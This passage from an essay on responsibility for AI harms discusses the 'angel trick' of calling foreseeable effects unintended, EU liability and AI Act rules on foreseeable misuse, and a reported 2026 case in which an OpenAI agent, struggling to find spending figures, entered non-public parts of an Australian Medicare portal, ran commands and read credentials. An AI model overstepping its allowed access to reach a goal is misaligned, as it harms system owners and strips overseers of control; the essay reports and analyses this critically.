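*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions Christian List's proposal that AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as organizations do. But an organization has money to pay a fine and members who can change its rules. If we "punish" a robot dog by switching it off, the owner bears the loss.

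### Harm that designers leave out of scope

Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock, two feminist scholars of science and technology, think the greater danger is that people will escape responsibility for harms they could have foreseen. *Unintended by Design* describes a coffee shop conversation in which an enthusiast for "smart cities" praises a central system that could clear traffic for ambulances. A colleague raises the risks of mass surveillance and of hackers disabling a whole city's traffic, and asks what use a faster ambulance is if the patient has to wait hours at the hospital. The enthusiast shrugs and replies, "There are always unintended consequences."

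She has just told him about the consequences, so he cannot call them unforeseeable. By calling them unintended, he treats them as somebody else's job. He adds that surveillance is a matter for policymakers and that hospitals have a separate budget. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", after an angel who follows God's orders and claims no power beyond a narrow task. They accept de Zwart's point that "unintended" hides effects that people expected, and add that designers readily claim credit when an unplanned effect turns out well, though the people Knobe questioned in the park would have given them little.

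The conversation is a composite of several that Parvin and Pollock have had, so it isn't evidence of how common the manoeuvre is. One of its examples, the hospital queue, also fits their charge badly. Patients would wait there without the traffic system, so the queue is a reason to spend the money on something else rather than a consequence of the system. Surveillance and hacking are better examples, because the system would create those risks.

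The enthusiast could also reply that some effects are impossible to foresee, as damage to the ozone layer was in 1930, and that every project has to limit what it studies. Both points are true, but neither justifies ignoring a risk that his colleague has just described. Whether the phrase is an evasion therefore depends on the effect and on what people knew at the time. A dated list of the risks a team considered, with its reasons for setting some aside, would often settle the question.

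### How European law draws the line

Two European Union laws make similar distinctions without requiring proof of what a developer privately intended. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for AI systems on the market to "high-risk" ones, such as programs that rank job applicants. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, meaning the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

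The provider must also assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, if the provider's instructions tell managers to read every application, but busy managers will predictably read only the ten that the program ranks highest, the provider must take this into account. It must also evaluate risks that come to light after the sale, so its initial ignorance does not excuse it indefinitely.

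These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has amended the Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation for damage caused by products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to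 develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The parents of the child the robot dog injured could therefore claim from its maker even if nobody had foreseen the gallop. Under the previous directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software that remains within the manufacturer's control.

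The maker may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence depends on what could be known, not on what the company knew. The relevant period includes any time after the sale when the company still controlled the product. Member states may exclude the defence.

The Directive shows that a legislature can decide who pays without deciding who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough, because a company could treat compensation as a running cost and never examine its own conduct. The Directive also covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

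### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the agent had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal files, login credentials and statistics, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

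The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the agent entered the portal on 18 June and that OpenAI learned of this in August. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologized.

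Kwon accepted that the breach "should not have happened", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports, and that OpenAI should have contacted ministers directly. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. But he called the breach accidental and suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites.

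The breach and the delay need separate judgements. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended or expected the breach. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing The Guardian, reports Kwon as saying that the company's models had reached government sites in ways they were not directed to. The remaining question is whether OpenAI was negligent. The general kind of behaviour was foreseeable, because researchers had argued since 2008 that capable systems would seek resources and access that nobody had offered them.

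OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorized contact with the internet. Kwon said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. If the company could have done the same in June, it gave up control it could have kept. This is some evidence of negligence, but people often look careless in hindsight, and judging this properly would require knowing what safeguards OpenAI had in June and what other careful developers were using.

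Responsibility for the delay in reporting is much easier to assign. People at OpenAI knew about the breach from August and could have reported it. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to discuss with technical people. People made those decisions, so the unpredictability of learning machines does not excuse the delay.

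In October, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law. The country's basic federal offence of unauthorized access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. If only the agent's own reasoning met that description, a prosecutor would struggle to show that any person had committed the offence. This gap in criminal law could exist even if OpenAI had been negligent. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which Kwon said the company would support. A reporting duty would make a delay like this one unlawful, though it would not make anyone guilty of the breach itself.

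The hearing provided some of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call accountability, because the company had to explain itself to elected politicians who could question and criticize it. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

Information Age also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Even if the company could not have foreseen such a breach in June, it can no longer plausibly call another one unforeseeable.
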